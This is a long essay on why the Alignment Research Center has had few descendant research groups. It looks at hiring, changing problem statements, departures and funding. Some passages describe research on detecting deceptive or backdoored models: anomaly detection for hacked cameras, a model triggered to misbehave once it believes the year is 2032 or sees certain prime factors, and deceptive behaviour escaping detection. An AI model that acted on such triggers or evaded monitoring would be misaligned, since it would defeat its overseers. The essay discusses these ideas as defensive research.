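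## Hiring and the work given to new researchers

Mark Xu and Gabriel Wu may never have wanted to run a programme of their own. ARC hired few people, chose them to advance its existing research, and gave them problems from it. Hiring few people and choosing them this way could both reduce the number of founders. Suppose one theorist in ten is inclined to start an agenda. A group that hires eight at random has a 43% chance of hiring nobody so inclined. If its hiring favours people who prefer to be given a problem, the proportion might fall to one in twenty, which would raise that chance to 66%. With forty hires, the chances would be 1.5% and 13%. So in a group as small as ARC, the small number of hires matters more than how they are selected.

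### From ELK enthusiasts to mathematicians

In its first hiring round, in early 2022, ARC wanted one or two researchers who were excited about proposing algorithms and counterexamples like those in the ELK report. It looked for creative people who might already have ideas for solving ELK, even ones that didn't work. Experience proving theorems or designing algorithms would help, as would having thought a lot about alignment, but applicants did not need a research background. Candidates had a two-hour remote interview and then spent a day on site, though ARC preferred a longer trial where possible. It offered staff $150,000 to $400,000 a year, depending on experience, and interns $15,000 a month.

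ARC's hiring criteria seem like good ones for finding future founders. ARC also expected early hires to help define its research, which would have been useful practice. But by June 2023 it had gained only one permanent researcher, Jacob Hilton.

By the 2023 hiring round, ARC's work on heuristic explanations had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so ARC put more weight on a strong theoretical background and was happy to take people who had never worked on alignment. Candidates did a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles at home, had a half-hour non-technical phone call, and spent a day on site. The puzzles were generally easier than olympiad problems. ARC told applicants that it ultimately cared about research ability, which it also tried to judge from their past work.

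Successful candidates could come as visiting researchers for one to three months, and ARC expected to invite about half of them to join full-time. It expected to hire people full-time immediately only if they had a clear research record. The salary range was the same as before. David Matolcsi probably came through this round, since he started that October.

ARC paused hiring in January 2024, about seven months after the round opened. People could still express interest, but ARC did not plan to process applications until it reopened hiring.

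By 2025 ARC was taking visiting researchers year-round, usually for ten weeks. People could still apply directly for a permanent post, but the requirements were much higher. An ARC advertisement from around this time, copied on the job site Weekday as *Researcher*, adds machine learning to the list of useful fields and again does not require experience in alignment.

When Paul Christiano returned to ARC in August 2026, he expected it to grow rapidly. ARC was then looking for an automation lead and a chief of staff, and planned another hiring round for researchers within a few months. The automation lead would build tools that let AI do more of ARC's technical work. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a job for an automation lead in Berkeley at $200,000 to $600,000 a year. The listing does not name the employer, but it is very probably for this job. The chief of staff would manage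 everything except the direction of research. Neither person would be hired to choose research problems, though both might give the existing researchers more time to do so.

### Subproblems and check-ins

In 2023 ARC's researchers spent most of their time working independently on a problem, and met a research adviser about twice a week. ARC usually broke its problems into smaller, more manageable ones first. It gave applicants three examples of the research:

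- A set of purely mathematical questions about matrix completion, which ARC warned were unusually difficult.
- An informal study of gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life, where cells turn on and off by simple rules.
- Fixing known faults in the method that passes a statistical summary through a neural network one layer at a time.

ARC took about three more years to publish a version of the layer-by-layer method that beat sampling on random networks. An adviser might have started a newcomer on the method by asking for a proof that its error shrinks as a network with random weights gets wider. That is a clear problem, but the adviser would already have decided that random weights are a fair first test and that width is what matters. The newcomer could solve it without learning how to make those decisions.

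ARC involved new people in some decisions about its research. It spent a significant part of its time on research priorities, often at a weekly group meeting, and in 2023 it wanted newcomers to help shape the research. It had three permanent researchers and at most three temporary ones, so a newcomer could easily have had a say.

A ten-week visit allows only about ten such meetings, though, and Matolcsi did not feel able to present ARC's plans even after fifteen months. The visit is also a trial period, so a visitor who wants a permanent job would probably do better to prove a useful lemma by week eight than to argue in week three that the whole approach is mistaken.

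In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist recounts a two-week visit that did not come through the usual process. He met Mike Winer at a workshop on AI and physics, took him to dinner when Winer came to Yale to give a talk, and was invited to visit. His daily work involved arguing with colleagues at a whiteboard about difficult combinatorics problems, which he found "astonishingly concrete". That fits his comparison of ARC to a university computer science lab, although ARC may give a short-term guest tidier problems than it gives its own staff.

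ARC's fellows at MATS work in much the same way. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and often for two or three. They typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research. Mentor and fellow choose a project together, based on ARC's goals and the fellow's preferences. According to MATS, projects can include finding counterexamples to proposed algorithms or studying the limits of whole classes of approach. Such projects would give a fellow some practice in deciding when to abandon an idea.

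### Does a mathematics test screen out founders?

Selecting applicants for mathematical skill would reduce the proportion who have their own research direction only if those people tended to be worse at mathematics. Suppose 100 people apply, 20 of them are good enough mathematicians, and 20 have their own research direction. If the two traits are unrelated, about four of the 20 good mathematicians will have their own direction, which is one in five, the same as among all the applicants.

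ARC may have lost more of these people before the test, because they did not apply. Matolcsi points out in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that they had little in writing to judge the agenda by. One reader of the 2023 announcement found it hard to justify dropping other work for ARC's, except by deferring to a vision that ARC had not yet explained. ARC replied that this was reasonable and that it hoped to publish a better case soon. People with strong opinions about what to work on would be less willing to take that vision on trust, so the applicants were probably more deferential than theorists in general.

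The criteria MATS lists for ARC's fellows have always included potential interest in joining ARC full-time by September 2027, which would put off anyone who hoped to start a group soon. An earlier version also required the ability to do productive research without a formal problem statement. MATS explained that ARC's researchers spend much of their time looking for the right way to formalise a problem, or working without a precise goal. A founder needs much the same ability, so ARC was not just looking for people to solve set problems.

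The version that names Christiano as a mentor, probably the newest, lists this ability as preferred rather than required. It instead requires good technical communication and an interest in ARC's higher-level agenda. This change is slightly odd for a group that was putting more effort into conceptual work by December 2026. Perhaps ARC had more well-defined problems to offer fellows by then.

ARC seems to have been short of people who could work on its broader questions. Winer wrote for ARC in June 2026 that working productively on what an AI should be aligned to requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and decent knowledge of the alignment field. Few people had both. A group that recruits mathematicians and physicists without asking for alignment experience should expect this problem, although its recruits can learn about the field later, as Winer himself hoped to do.

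Anthropic used quite different criteria for a residency whose applications closed in November 2026. It wanted professors, technical founders and very senior engineers, arguing that AI research increasingly depends on being able to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing. It did not ask for a background in machine learning. But these residents were still to work on problems outlined by Anthropic's researchers. Giving newcomers an existing problem is a normal way to introduce them to a field, and does not necessarily mean the employer doubts their judgement.

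The careers of ARC's own researchers also count against the idea that its later criteria excluded founders. George Robinson, who has come closest to starting a group, trained as a number theorist and could meet the criteria without an alignment background. Matolcsi, who probably took the puzzle test, later questioned the whole plan. Xu was at ARC before any of these hiring rounds and has no known independent agenda.

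Information about the people ARC turned away would be better evidence, but little is public. ARC has not published how many people applied, how many passed the test or how many visitors received offers. Its figure of about half was a forecast. Visitors may have left because ARC thought their research was weak, because they disagreed with the agenda or because they had a better offer. It would suggest that ARC selected against founders if many of those who left had strong research ideas of their own, and that selection at this stage made little difference if they were much like the people who stayed.

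### Doctoral groups also choose narrowly

Narrow hiring and assigned problems are not enough to explain why a research group has few descendants. Some professors of number theory take only one or two students a year, choose them for their mathematical ability and give each of them a first problem, yet have dozens of former students running groups of their own.

A professor who takes two students a year for thirty years trains sixty, but ARC has existed for much less time. Even a professor's best students leave after several years, whereas ARC tries to keep its best visitors and the others leave after about ten weeks. The people with the most training and, presumably, the most promise are therefore the least likely to start agendas elsewhere. This would reduce the number of descendants even if ARC were excellent at recognising and training future founders.

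ARC could perhaps have trained more people. With three visitors at a time, each staying ten weeks, it could have hosted about fifteen a year, roughly as many as it probably hosted in its first five years in total. But if each visitor met an adviser twice a week, that would have meant six meetings a week, and in 2023 ARC had only three permanent researchers to hold them. MIRI's workshops and ARC's own ELK contest reached more people with less staff time, but taught each person much less.

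ARC expected to stay on similar theoretical problems until it became more pessimistic about solving them or grew enough to branch out. If one hard problem is worth solving quickly, a small group can reasonably hire people who can help with it and keep those who do it well. ARC's stated plans don't include training people to start other groups, and for most of its existence it has been too small to branch out itself. The growth Christiano expects could change that, but more staff will lead to more descendant agendas only if some of them leave.

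## Changing problem statements and an all-or-nothing standard

Anyone who leaves ARC to start a group needs a problem that will stay worth working on for several years. ARC has restated its central problem several times since 2021, so people who left midway may have taken a version that ARC soon dropped. The worst-case standard could also leave departing researchers with nothing to build on. If a single counterexample is enough to reject a proposal, a theorist might spend two years at ARC and leave with only a list of refuted ideas.

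### From honest answers to explanations

In 2021 the problem was ELK, and Christiano and his co-authors looked for a training strategy that would rule out the human simulator. In October 2024, Jacob Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* listed most of the strategies in the ELK report as alternatives ARC was no longer pursuing. ARC still wanted to tell a real diamond from a hacked camera, but now hoped to do so by working out why the model predicts what it does.

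By late 2022 Christiano had a three-step plan for this, which he described in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*. ARC would define "explanation" mathematically, find explanations for a model's important behaviours, and then check whether a new instance of a behaviour happened for the usual reason. He thought finding the explanations was the main technical risk, and he expected significant progress on the other two steps within six months.

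Mathematicians already use the kind of argument ARC wanted to define, though nobody has written down general rules for it. A number near *n* is prime with probability about 1/ln *n*. If the primality of *n* and *n* + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln *n*)². The sum of this over all *n* is infinite, so there should be infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. This heuristic explanation is not a proof, and more information can overturn it. The same calculation predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. ARC wanted a formal language in which a computer could make similar estimates about a neural network and correct them when it learned new information.

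ARC's theorists tried to define the language by listing properties that a good estimator should have, but they made less progress than they had hoped. By the time David Matolcsi left in January 2025, ARC had made the general language a lower priority so that it could concentrate on neural networks. In the comments on his overview, Hilton replied to the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who liked the work on independence but saw little evidence that a whole alignment plan should be based on it. Vaintrob compared the plan to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from cellular automata. Hilton thought Vaintrob's critique was probably the best he had read of the agenda, and did not claim to have fully answered it. He wrote that, with hindsight, ARC had focused too much on specific properties that an estimator should have.

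### Unusual reasons and rare disasters

ARC had two uses in mind for explanations. One was mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano introduced in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* as a follow-up to ELK. The idea is to collect cases in which people are sure that the diamond is safe, and explain why the camera shows it. If the camera shows the diamond in a new case but the usual explanation doesn't apply, the detector raises an alarm. This method doesn't require training the model to answer questions honestly.

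Deciding which reasons count as usual is difficult. In one of Matolcsi's examples, a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI builds its own swarm to stop them. The diamond is safe, but nothing like this happened in the earlier cases. A strict detector would raise a false alarm here, but loosening it might let real tampering through. Matolcsi expected constant false alarms, while his colleagues expected them only in stranger situations, but there was no algorithm to test. ARC had mostly set this work aside by June 2026, more than three years after Christiano expected significant progress on it.

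The other use was low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model does something too rare to show up in samples. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton imagined a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Testers could show it news articles with false dates, but it might notice that the details don't fit. They could instead describe a huge range of possible articles, with names and events filled in at random, only a tiny fraction of which would fool the model. If they could read the model's internals, they might see that it behaves badly whenever three particular neurons fire together. They could then estimate how likely the bad behaviour is, and train against it, without finding an article that fools the model.

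The first experiments were much simpler. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used small language models and treated the choice of one particular unlikely word as the catastrophe. Gabriel Wu is the student whose thesis grew out of the same research. Each word had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. ARC's best method split the model's internal activity on each run into two parts and recombined parts from different runs. If the two parts are roughly independent, a thousand runs would give a million artificial cases.

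This beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which does not need an explanation of the model. ARC still had theoretical reasons to expect methods like its own to win eventually, and it went back to simpler networks to find out how.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC had no benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough until 2025, when Eric Neyman and his colleagues proposed the matching sampling principle in ARC's *Competing with sampling*. The principle made random sampling the benchmark.

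Let *M* be the network, *x* a random input and *c* a randomly chosen context, which amounts to a question about the network. The aim is to estimate the average of *M*(*c*, *x*) over all *x*. Someone who runs the network on 1/ε² random inputs and takes the average can expect a squared error of ε² × Var(*M*), where Var(*M*) is the variance of the output as *x* changes. ARC conjectures that for every type of network there is a mechanistic estimator *G*, and for every particular network an explanation roughly no longer than the network itself, such that

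average of (*G*'s estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × average of Var(*M*).

Both outer averages are over the contexts *c*. *G* may take no longer than some fixed multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs. If ε is 0.01, *G* may take roughly as long as 10,000 runs, and its squared error must be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance.

If there were only one question, the explanation could contain the answer, and *G* could copy it. The contexts prevent this, because an explanation of limited length can't list the answers to an enormous number of possible questions. It has to describe something about how the network works instead.

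Neyman gave an example of how an explanation can help. A circuit takes 100 bits as input and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs. Distinguishing this from 50% takes about 10,000 random samples. If the explanation includes the fact that only the first ten bits matter, *G* can check all 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

The savings are far larger for rare events, such as Neyman's example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each true one time in a million. Its probability is 10^-18, so sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find one case, against about three million for an estimator given the conditions. The estimate relies heavily on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

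An explanation is useful only if somebody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the conjecture, in which an algorithm monitors the network during training and builds the explanation in about the same time as training takes. This would double the cost of training, which Neyman considered a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

### What worked in 2026

In May 2026 Wilson Wu and colleagues proved that other methods can beat sampling on random networks that are wide enough for their depth. When the allowed error is small enough, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers a restricted class of networks, but the experiments used a more standard kind. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most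 elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

Wu and colleagues also tested their method on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%. It outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were close to one in 57 million.

These networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing, including how to deceive. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method. They suspected this was because their guarantees apply only to random weights.

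ARC has explained only tiny trained networks. The smallest one that Hilton discusses has ten parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers. It should change its answer exactly where the numbers are equal, but the boundary it learned is slightly off. The angle between the learned boundary and the correct one gives an error rate of about 1 in (2π × 2^11), or one in 13,000, which agrees closely with the measured rate. This calculation takes a handful of steps, while sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on a network with 432 parameters. Mike Winer wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning learned structure into useful advice for an estimator. He thought that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

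### Why Matolcsi stopped believing in the plan

Matolcsi left before ARC adopted the matching sampling principle, and most of his objections in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* concern the earlier plan to find an explanation for everything important a model does.

Matolcsi worried most about what ARC calls empirical regularities. A language model that reads "Barack" will probably continue with "Obama". The reason lies in American history rather than in the network, so ARC would have to accept this pattern as a brute fact about the data. But someone could also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, and a deceptive model could then go undetected. ARC needed a way to distinguish the two cases, and Matolcsi thought it was avoiding the question because nobody knew how to make progress on it. A former colleague largely conceded this objection in 2025.

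He also doubted that a search for explanations could allocate its compute sensibly. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory, which plays no part in the model's behaviour, and never reach the parts that matter for deception. ARC could limit the search to explaining what the model understands. But Matolcsi couldn't see what "understands" would mean for the tiny networks ARC was studying, whose only task was to find the second-largest number in a list.

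Low probability estimation had a similar weakness. A model might behave well until it sees the prime factors of some enormous number that nobody can yet factor. Randomly generated inputs would almost never include those factors, so even a perfect estimate of the chance of bad behavior would be too close to zero to use in training. ARC acknowledged this and hoped that more sophisticated versions of the method would deal with it.

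Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious plan would work at roughly zero, and said this was why he left. His colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. He worried that his figure sounded overconfident, but thought that with so much at stake, he would have felt obliged to stay if the chance were any higher. He still thought ARC had a decent chance of discovering some useful technique along the way.

### Christiano's reply

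Christiano answered these objections in 2026, after returning to ARC. He thought the group now had much clearer answers than in 2025, and described them as "less ambiguous, more falsifiable". He did not claim that Matolcsi would find them more reassuring.

In 2025 ARC was willing to treat some facts about pure computation as brute facts, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano agreed that this was worrying, because people might then treat a model's honesty the same way. ARC now expects to explain everything that follows from computation alone. For example, if losing its queen makes a chess program much less likely to beat a particular opponent, ARC should be able to estimate the drop more accurately than it could by playing a set of test games. Only facts about the outside world, such as which name follows "Barack", would have to come from data.

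He thought a sensible search for such facts would favor simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack." "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search should not treat it as a basic fact about the world.

ARC also no longer expects to limit its explanations. Christiano imagines a single explanation that covers all the structure the network has learned. It would have about as many parameters as the network, perhaps a trillion, and the search would build it up during training. The estimator would check the many details that have no underlying structure, as far as its computing time allows.

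This answers the question about gravity only if such a complete explanation can be found. Christiano conceded that the changes make the agenda look a lot more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. The gap between 432 parameters and a trillion shows how large that difficulty is, although ARC wants to search for explanations of large networks automatically rather than have people write them by hand. Matolcsi said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond, so it is unclear whether the new answers would have changed his mind.

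When Christiano returned, he gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that finding them is feasible for neural networks. He still considers the work an exceptional opportunity because success would be so valuable.

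### People who stop believing rarely continue the work

Someone who gives the plan a 10% chance of success can reasonably devote a career to it, and ARC is the obvious place to do so. Someone who gives it no chance has good reason to leave ARC and no reason to pursue the same plan elsewhere. The people who leave would then tend to be those who would not continue ARC's agenda, even if ARC had trained them well.

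MIRI interrupted this sorting when it closed its theory team, because people who still believed in the research, such as Abram Demski, had to continue it elsewhere. ARC has never closed its theory team, and of the people known to have left, only George Robinson clearly wants to continue the agenda outside ARC.

But a researcher who doubts ARC's solution can still believe in its problem, and working on the problem is enough to make an agenda a descendant. Matolcsi himself described a possible starting point. Suppose an AI hacks two cameras to hide a theft, and someone deletes half of its planned actions. One camera may then show a diamond and the other an empty vault. If the AI was honestly guarding the diamond, deleting half of its actions might let a thief in, but the cameras would still agree. Researchers could therefore disrupt a model's plans or internal activity and look for contradictions.

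Matolcsi thought that experiments of this kind were very promising, although he saw several ways the method could fail and little connection to the rest of ARC's agenda. A group that used them to detect tampering would have continued work on ARC's original problem without ARC's theory of explanations. He supported other people doing this work but did not start a group himself. His disbelief in ARC's plan explains why he did not continue it, but not why he didn't start something else.

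### Did ARC drop what people took with them?

If ARC's changing problem statements kept people from founding their own agendas, we would expect those who left to have been working on something ARC later gave up. There are four cases to compare.

| Name | Left | Subject at ARC | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Matolcsi | January 2025 | Explaining behaviour relevant to catastrophes | ARC no longer plans to ration explanations |
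| Gabriel Wu | Before March 2025 | Rare outputs and layer-by-layer estimates | Central to the 2026 results |
| Mark Xu | By August 2025 | Anomaly detection, at least in 2023 | Mostly set aside by June 2026 |
| George Robinson | Between August 2025 and September 2026 | Beating random sampling | Still central |

Gabriel Wu is a clear counterexample. His subject was about to become more important at ARC, and Neyman recommended his thesis to readers who wanted to know more about mechanistic estimates. But Wu went to OpenAI. Matolcsi left with a problem that ARC later dropped, but he had already stopped believing in the plan. Robinson left with a current problem and is the closest to founding a group, as this explanation would predict. Xu might be the best example of someone who left with a problem that ARC dropped, but what he was working on when he left and what he has done since are not public.

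The problems also changed less than their names suggest. In 2023, Xu described the theory of heuristic arguments to Filan as a way to define anomalies precisely, so ARC was working on both at once. Hilton now regards "mechanistic estimate" as essentially another term for "heuristic explanation". Someone who left in 2022 to develop the layer-by-layer technique in that year's paper would have had a useful research topic for at least four years, but ARC's later work would have been much less help to someone who left to train honest reporters.

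MIRI's problems changed too, but Vanessa Kosoy moved from logical uncertainty to learning agents and still founded a group. Demski kept working on an older problem after MIRI had given up on the whole field. When a group drops a problem, it can even help a founder who wants to work on it, because the founder then has less competition.

It probably matters more whether a problem is precise enough for others to pursue without the group. Anomaly detection was not, because ARC never turned it into a mathematical conjecture. *MAD Agenda*, a post on a personal website, still proposes some conjectures about anomaly detection and invites people in the Boston area to collaborate. But its writer planned to define the problems better before recruiting anyone, which would not have been necessary if they had been more precise to begin with.

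### What a counterexample leaves behind

ARC acknowledges in its statement of method that a worst-case standard "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". Some of those strategies could have supported a practical research programme. A probe that detects most lies is useful even if it would fail on some conceivable model, and researchers outside ARC built careers partly on such methods. Someone trained to look for the one case where a method fails might dismiss them too early.

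Still, ARC saw value in partial results. In 2022 Christiano expected less than half of ARC's total impact to come from what he called decisive solutions, which would remove the existing reasons to fear that AI might deliberately disempower humanity. If explanations turned out to be too hard to find in general, he hoped for "consolation prizes", such as a set of algorithms that work in practice though not in the worst case, or a precise goal for other people's research on how neural networks work. Clear examples of explanations that are too hard to find would also be useful, since they would show where the difficulty lies.

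ARC took the same attitude toward its prizes for mathematical problems. According to its blog, it received several entries on matrix completion that it considered useful, although none was a complete solution. ARC used the worst-case standard mainly to choose which algorithms to pursue, and people could still learn something from an algorithm that failed.

Such lessons are harder to turn into an independent programme. Counterexamples from the ELK period showed that many training strategies could fail, but they did not give a newcomer an obvious next experiment. A mathematician who refutes a conjecture has at least proved a theorem, whereas many of ARC's early counterexamples were plausible stories, useful mainly to people who already care about the same worst case. This may well have made it harder to leave ARC with an agenda before 2025, although no former researcher has given it as a reason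 for not starting one.

The newer problems allow for partial success. A method that beats sampling on shallow networks is useful even if it loses on deep ones. By the end of 2025, ARC also had methods for estimating how often a random logic puzzle is satisfied and for estimating the permanent of a random matrix. A researcher who doubts that ARC will ever align a powerful AI could still work on any of these problems.

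Few people have had the chance to leave ARC and keep working on one of these problems. Matolcsi and Gabriel Wu left too early. If Robinson was still on the staff list for the rest of 2025, he left at most about a year before December 2026. Christiano thinks that if ARC's bet fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months of his return, which would be between February and August 2027. ARC might then change its problem again, and Robinson would have to decide whether the old one was still worth pursuing in London.

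## The pull of evaluation, laboratory and government work

George Robinson could also drop the London plan and take a job at an evaluation group, an AI company or a government, where he would have colleagues, a salary and results within months. To start a theory group, he has to raise money, recruit people and perhaps wait years to find out whether the idea was good. MIRI's researchers faced the same choice in 2015, but AI systems could do much less then, and few employers wanted anyone to study their risks. As the systems improved, people who might once have founded an agenda had better alternatives.

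They may also have felt short of time. Vanessa Kosoy took at least three years after becoming a MIRI associate to state an agenda. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original proposal for AI debate with Paul Christiano, said he thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years. Anyone who shares his forecast and works at Kosoy's pace would expect to have only a stated agenda by the time its results were needed.

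Experiments are also more rewarding from day to day. Irving thinks AI companies do hardly any theory because their researchers have learned from long experience that experiments work, and they get "dopamine hits" from each success. ARC's theorists often meet people who do more applied work. According to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, ARC's office is in Constellation, a shared workspace with fifteen to twenty safety organisations. But many of those organisations are small teams working on a single problem, so ARC's staff also meet many people who have started organisations.

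### METR grew next to the theory team

METR is the most visible of these alternatives, and it began inside ARC. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had earlier hired at OpenAI, ran it as ARC Evals, with Christiano and Holden Karnofsky as advisers. The group announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and took the name METR on 4 December. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months.

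METR grew while ARC's theory team stayed at about five people, but that doesn't show that anyone gave up theory for evaluations. David Matolcsi, who worked on the theory side, says that the two teams' work was completely separate and that they shared an organisation only for convenience. ARC Evals, as METR was then called, described itself as "largely siloed from ARC's other work".

A theorist could still have changed teams, but there is no known case. Several of METR's staff came from elsewhere. Lawrence Chan had been at Redwood Research and Megan Kinniment at the Centre on Long-Term Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute, according to their MATS profiles, *Lawrence Chan* and *Megan Kinniment*. METR's *Josh Clymer* lists the Center for AI Safety as his previous employer. METR's *Emma Abele* credits her with helping to turn Barnes's project into an independent nonprofit, but doesn't connect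 her with ARC's theorists. These are only a few of METR's staff, and it is not known where several of ARC's visitors went next, so one of those visitors may have joined METR.

METR probably took some of Christiano's attention away from the theorists. METR's *Paul Christiano* describes him as a former technical adviser and board member who is no longer affiliated with the group. The theory team was small and relied on him for direction, so even a few hours a week might have mattered. The amount of time he gave METR is not public. In any case, this would have slowed ARC's research more than it reduced the number of founders.

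### Where people went, and why

The table separates the reasons people have given from reasons that an outsider might guess.

| Name | Went to | Stated reason | Possible further reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | US AI Safety Institute | None known | Influence on how governments test AI |
| David Matolcsi | European AI Office | Left ARC because he no longer believed in its plan | Influence on regulation |
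| Gabriel Wu | OpenAI | None known | Pay, or access to large models |
| George Robinson | Independent research | Wants to lead work on ARC's agenda | |

Three of these four moves fit the idea that other work drew people away from theory, but the stated reasons support it much less well. Matolcsi has said he left ARC for reasons other than a better offer. The job in Brussels may explain why he didn't start something else, but he has not said so. Christiano founded ARC, so he could not have become a descendant of it wherever he went.

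Wu is the best example, since he had something close to an agenda when he took a job at a company. If Irving is right that the companies do hardly any theory, a theorist who joins one will usually have to change subject, as Wu may have done. But Wu had just finished his undergraduate degree, and many people at that stage would choose a job over founding a research group, whatever the state of AI.

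If Matolcsi and Wu would otherwise have been as likely to found an agenda as the nine theorists who left MIRI, their new jobs reduced ARC's expected number of descendants by roughly 0.2 on the strict definition (2 × 1/9) and 0.9 on the generous one (2 × 4/9). The actual reduction was probably smaller, because Matolcsi had lost faith in the plan and Wu had much less experience than most people who left MIRI.

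Governments had more jobs to offer than in the 2010s. The UK's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The EU office was smaller and found it harder to hire. It had 140 staff in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Neither body existed when MIRI was hiring its theorists. Irving says the UK institute finds strong junior people much more easily than senior researchers. If other governments have the same difficulty, they would be keenest to hire people who can direct research, and those people are also the most likely to found an agenda.

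Irving thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or nonprofits. He believes they overrate the importance of their own agenda, which the company would partly continue without them. This argument is much weaker for ARC's theorists, because if one of five people leaves, hardly anyone else is available to take over the work.

The same kinds of work have tempted MIRI's alumni since about 2020, and some founded agendas anyway. Alex Altair started Dovetail's fellowship in 2024, when METR was already independent and governments were hiring. Evan Hubinger took a job at Anthropic and built a team there, so a company job doesn't rule out a descendant agenda. Other work may have made everyone less likely to found an agenda, but it can't easily explain a difference between the two groups unless it affected ARC's people more.

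### Pay and money for theory

ARC offered its researchers $150,000 to $400,000 a year in 2022 and 2023. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, from March 2026, lists $250,000 to $450,000, and another from that year, *Member of Technical Staff*, lists $286,000 to $503,000. METR's ranges are higher but date from about three years later, and the automation lead ARC was seeking in 2026 could probably earn more. Pay alone would not have been a strong reason to leave ARC for METR.

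Pay would have been a much stronger reason not to found anything. Altair ran a fellowship on $60,000, Kosoy's two-person group spent less in a year than METR now offers a single researcher at the top of its range, and Abram Demski was out of work when he asked for funding in 2024. These examples are all from the 2020s, so they don't show whether a founder gives up more income now than in MIRI's early years.

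MIRI's total spending was at least $5.4 million in each year from 2019 to 2023. EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* says that ARC had received over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022. That was one funder's contribution over ARC's first fifteen months, enough to pay one or two of its researchers for a year.

In 2026 the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, awarded $160 million to Resolution, the nonprofit Irving co-founded. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million of this is guaranteed and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. The guaranteed part would have funded MIRI for twenty years at $5.4 million a year, though Resolution will spend some of it on computing that MIRI never needed. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually pay, but does not try to match the shares that leading AI companies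 give their staff.

Smaller teams can also apply for more money than before. The UK institute's alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million fund, and OpenAI committed another $7.5 million to it in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, partly to support conceptual work outside the big companies. According to Resolution, a shortage of experienced researchers to join founding teams is one of the things now holding back spending on alignment.

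This money came too late to affect most of the people who have left ARC. Matolcsi and Wu had left by March 2025. A theorist who left then would have seen large organisations hiring while someone as established as Demski struggled to get paid. Robinson has better prospects. If he still can't start a group in London, a general lack of money for theory will be a less convincing explanation.

### Irving's new organisation

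Irving's career shows that someone with attractive jobs in companies and government could still choose to found a theory group, although that group, Resolution, is not a descendant of ARC.

When he left Google DeepMind for the UK institute in December 2023, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He believed that most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, which have the largest models. In May 2026 he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving to start a nonprofit, and called his earlier view "a bad take" because independent researchers had far more scope than he had realised.

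He left because his partner was better off in the United States, and he still recommends government work, so his departure is not evidence that the work had lost its appeal. His decision to found an organization is more informative, since he could have gone back to a company in the Bay Area. He and his co-founders explained that safety research at the companies had settled on too few approaches, and that someone who joined with a promise of freedom to try others would find it hard "to escape the draw towards urgent pre-ASI safety work", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. They expect to feel the same draw and hope that a varied set of projects will protect them from it.

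Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported the launch in June in *Import AI 461* (Clark 2026). Resolution later said that six weeks passed between its first conversation with Coefficient Giving and the confirmed grant. Few founders could expect funding that quickly. Irving had led research at DeepMind and been chief scientist of a government institute, and a former ARC visitor with one paper would be in a much weaker position. Resolution does not currently plan to take people who need substantial mentoring, and it admits that it may worsen the shortage of founders by recruiting potential founders.

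Resolution has already recruited some researchers from MIRI. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists the members as Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and himself. They plan to continue research in the spirit of MIRI's old team, and they joined partly for the chance to speed it up with AI. Demski and Garrabrant had been on their own since MIRI closed its theory team, so joining Resolution gives their work much more stable support.

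If someone trained at MIRI leads the new team, the team counts as MIRI's fourth strict descendant. ARC's expected number of strict descendants then rises from 0.55 to 0.74, and the chance that ARC would have none falls from 57% to 48%, which is still close to even.

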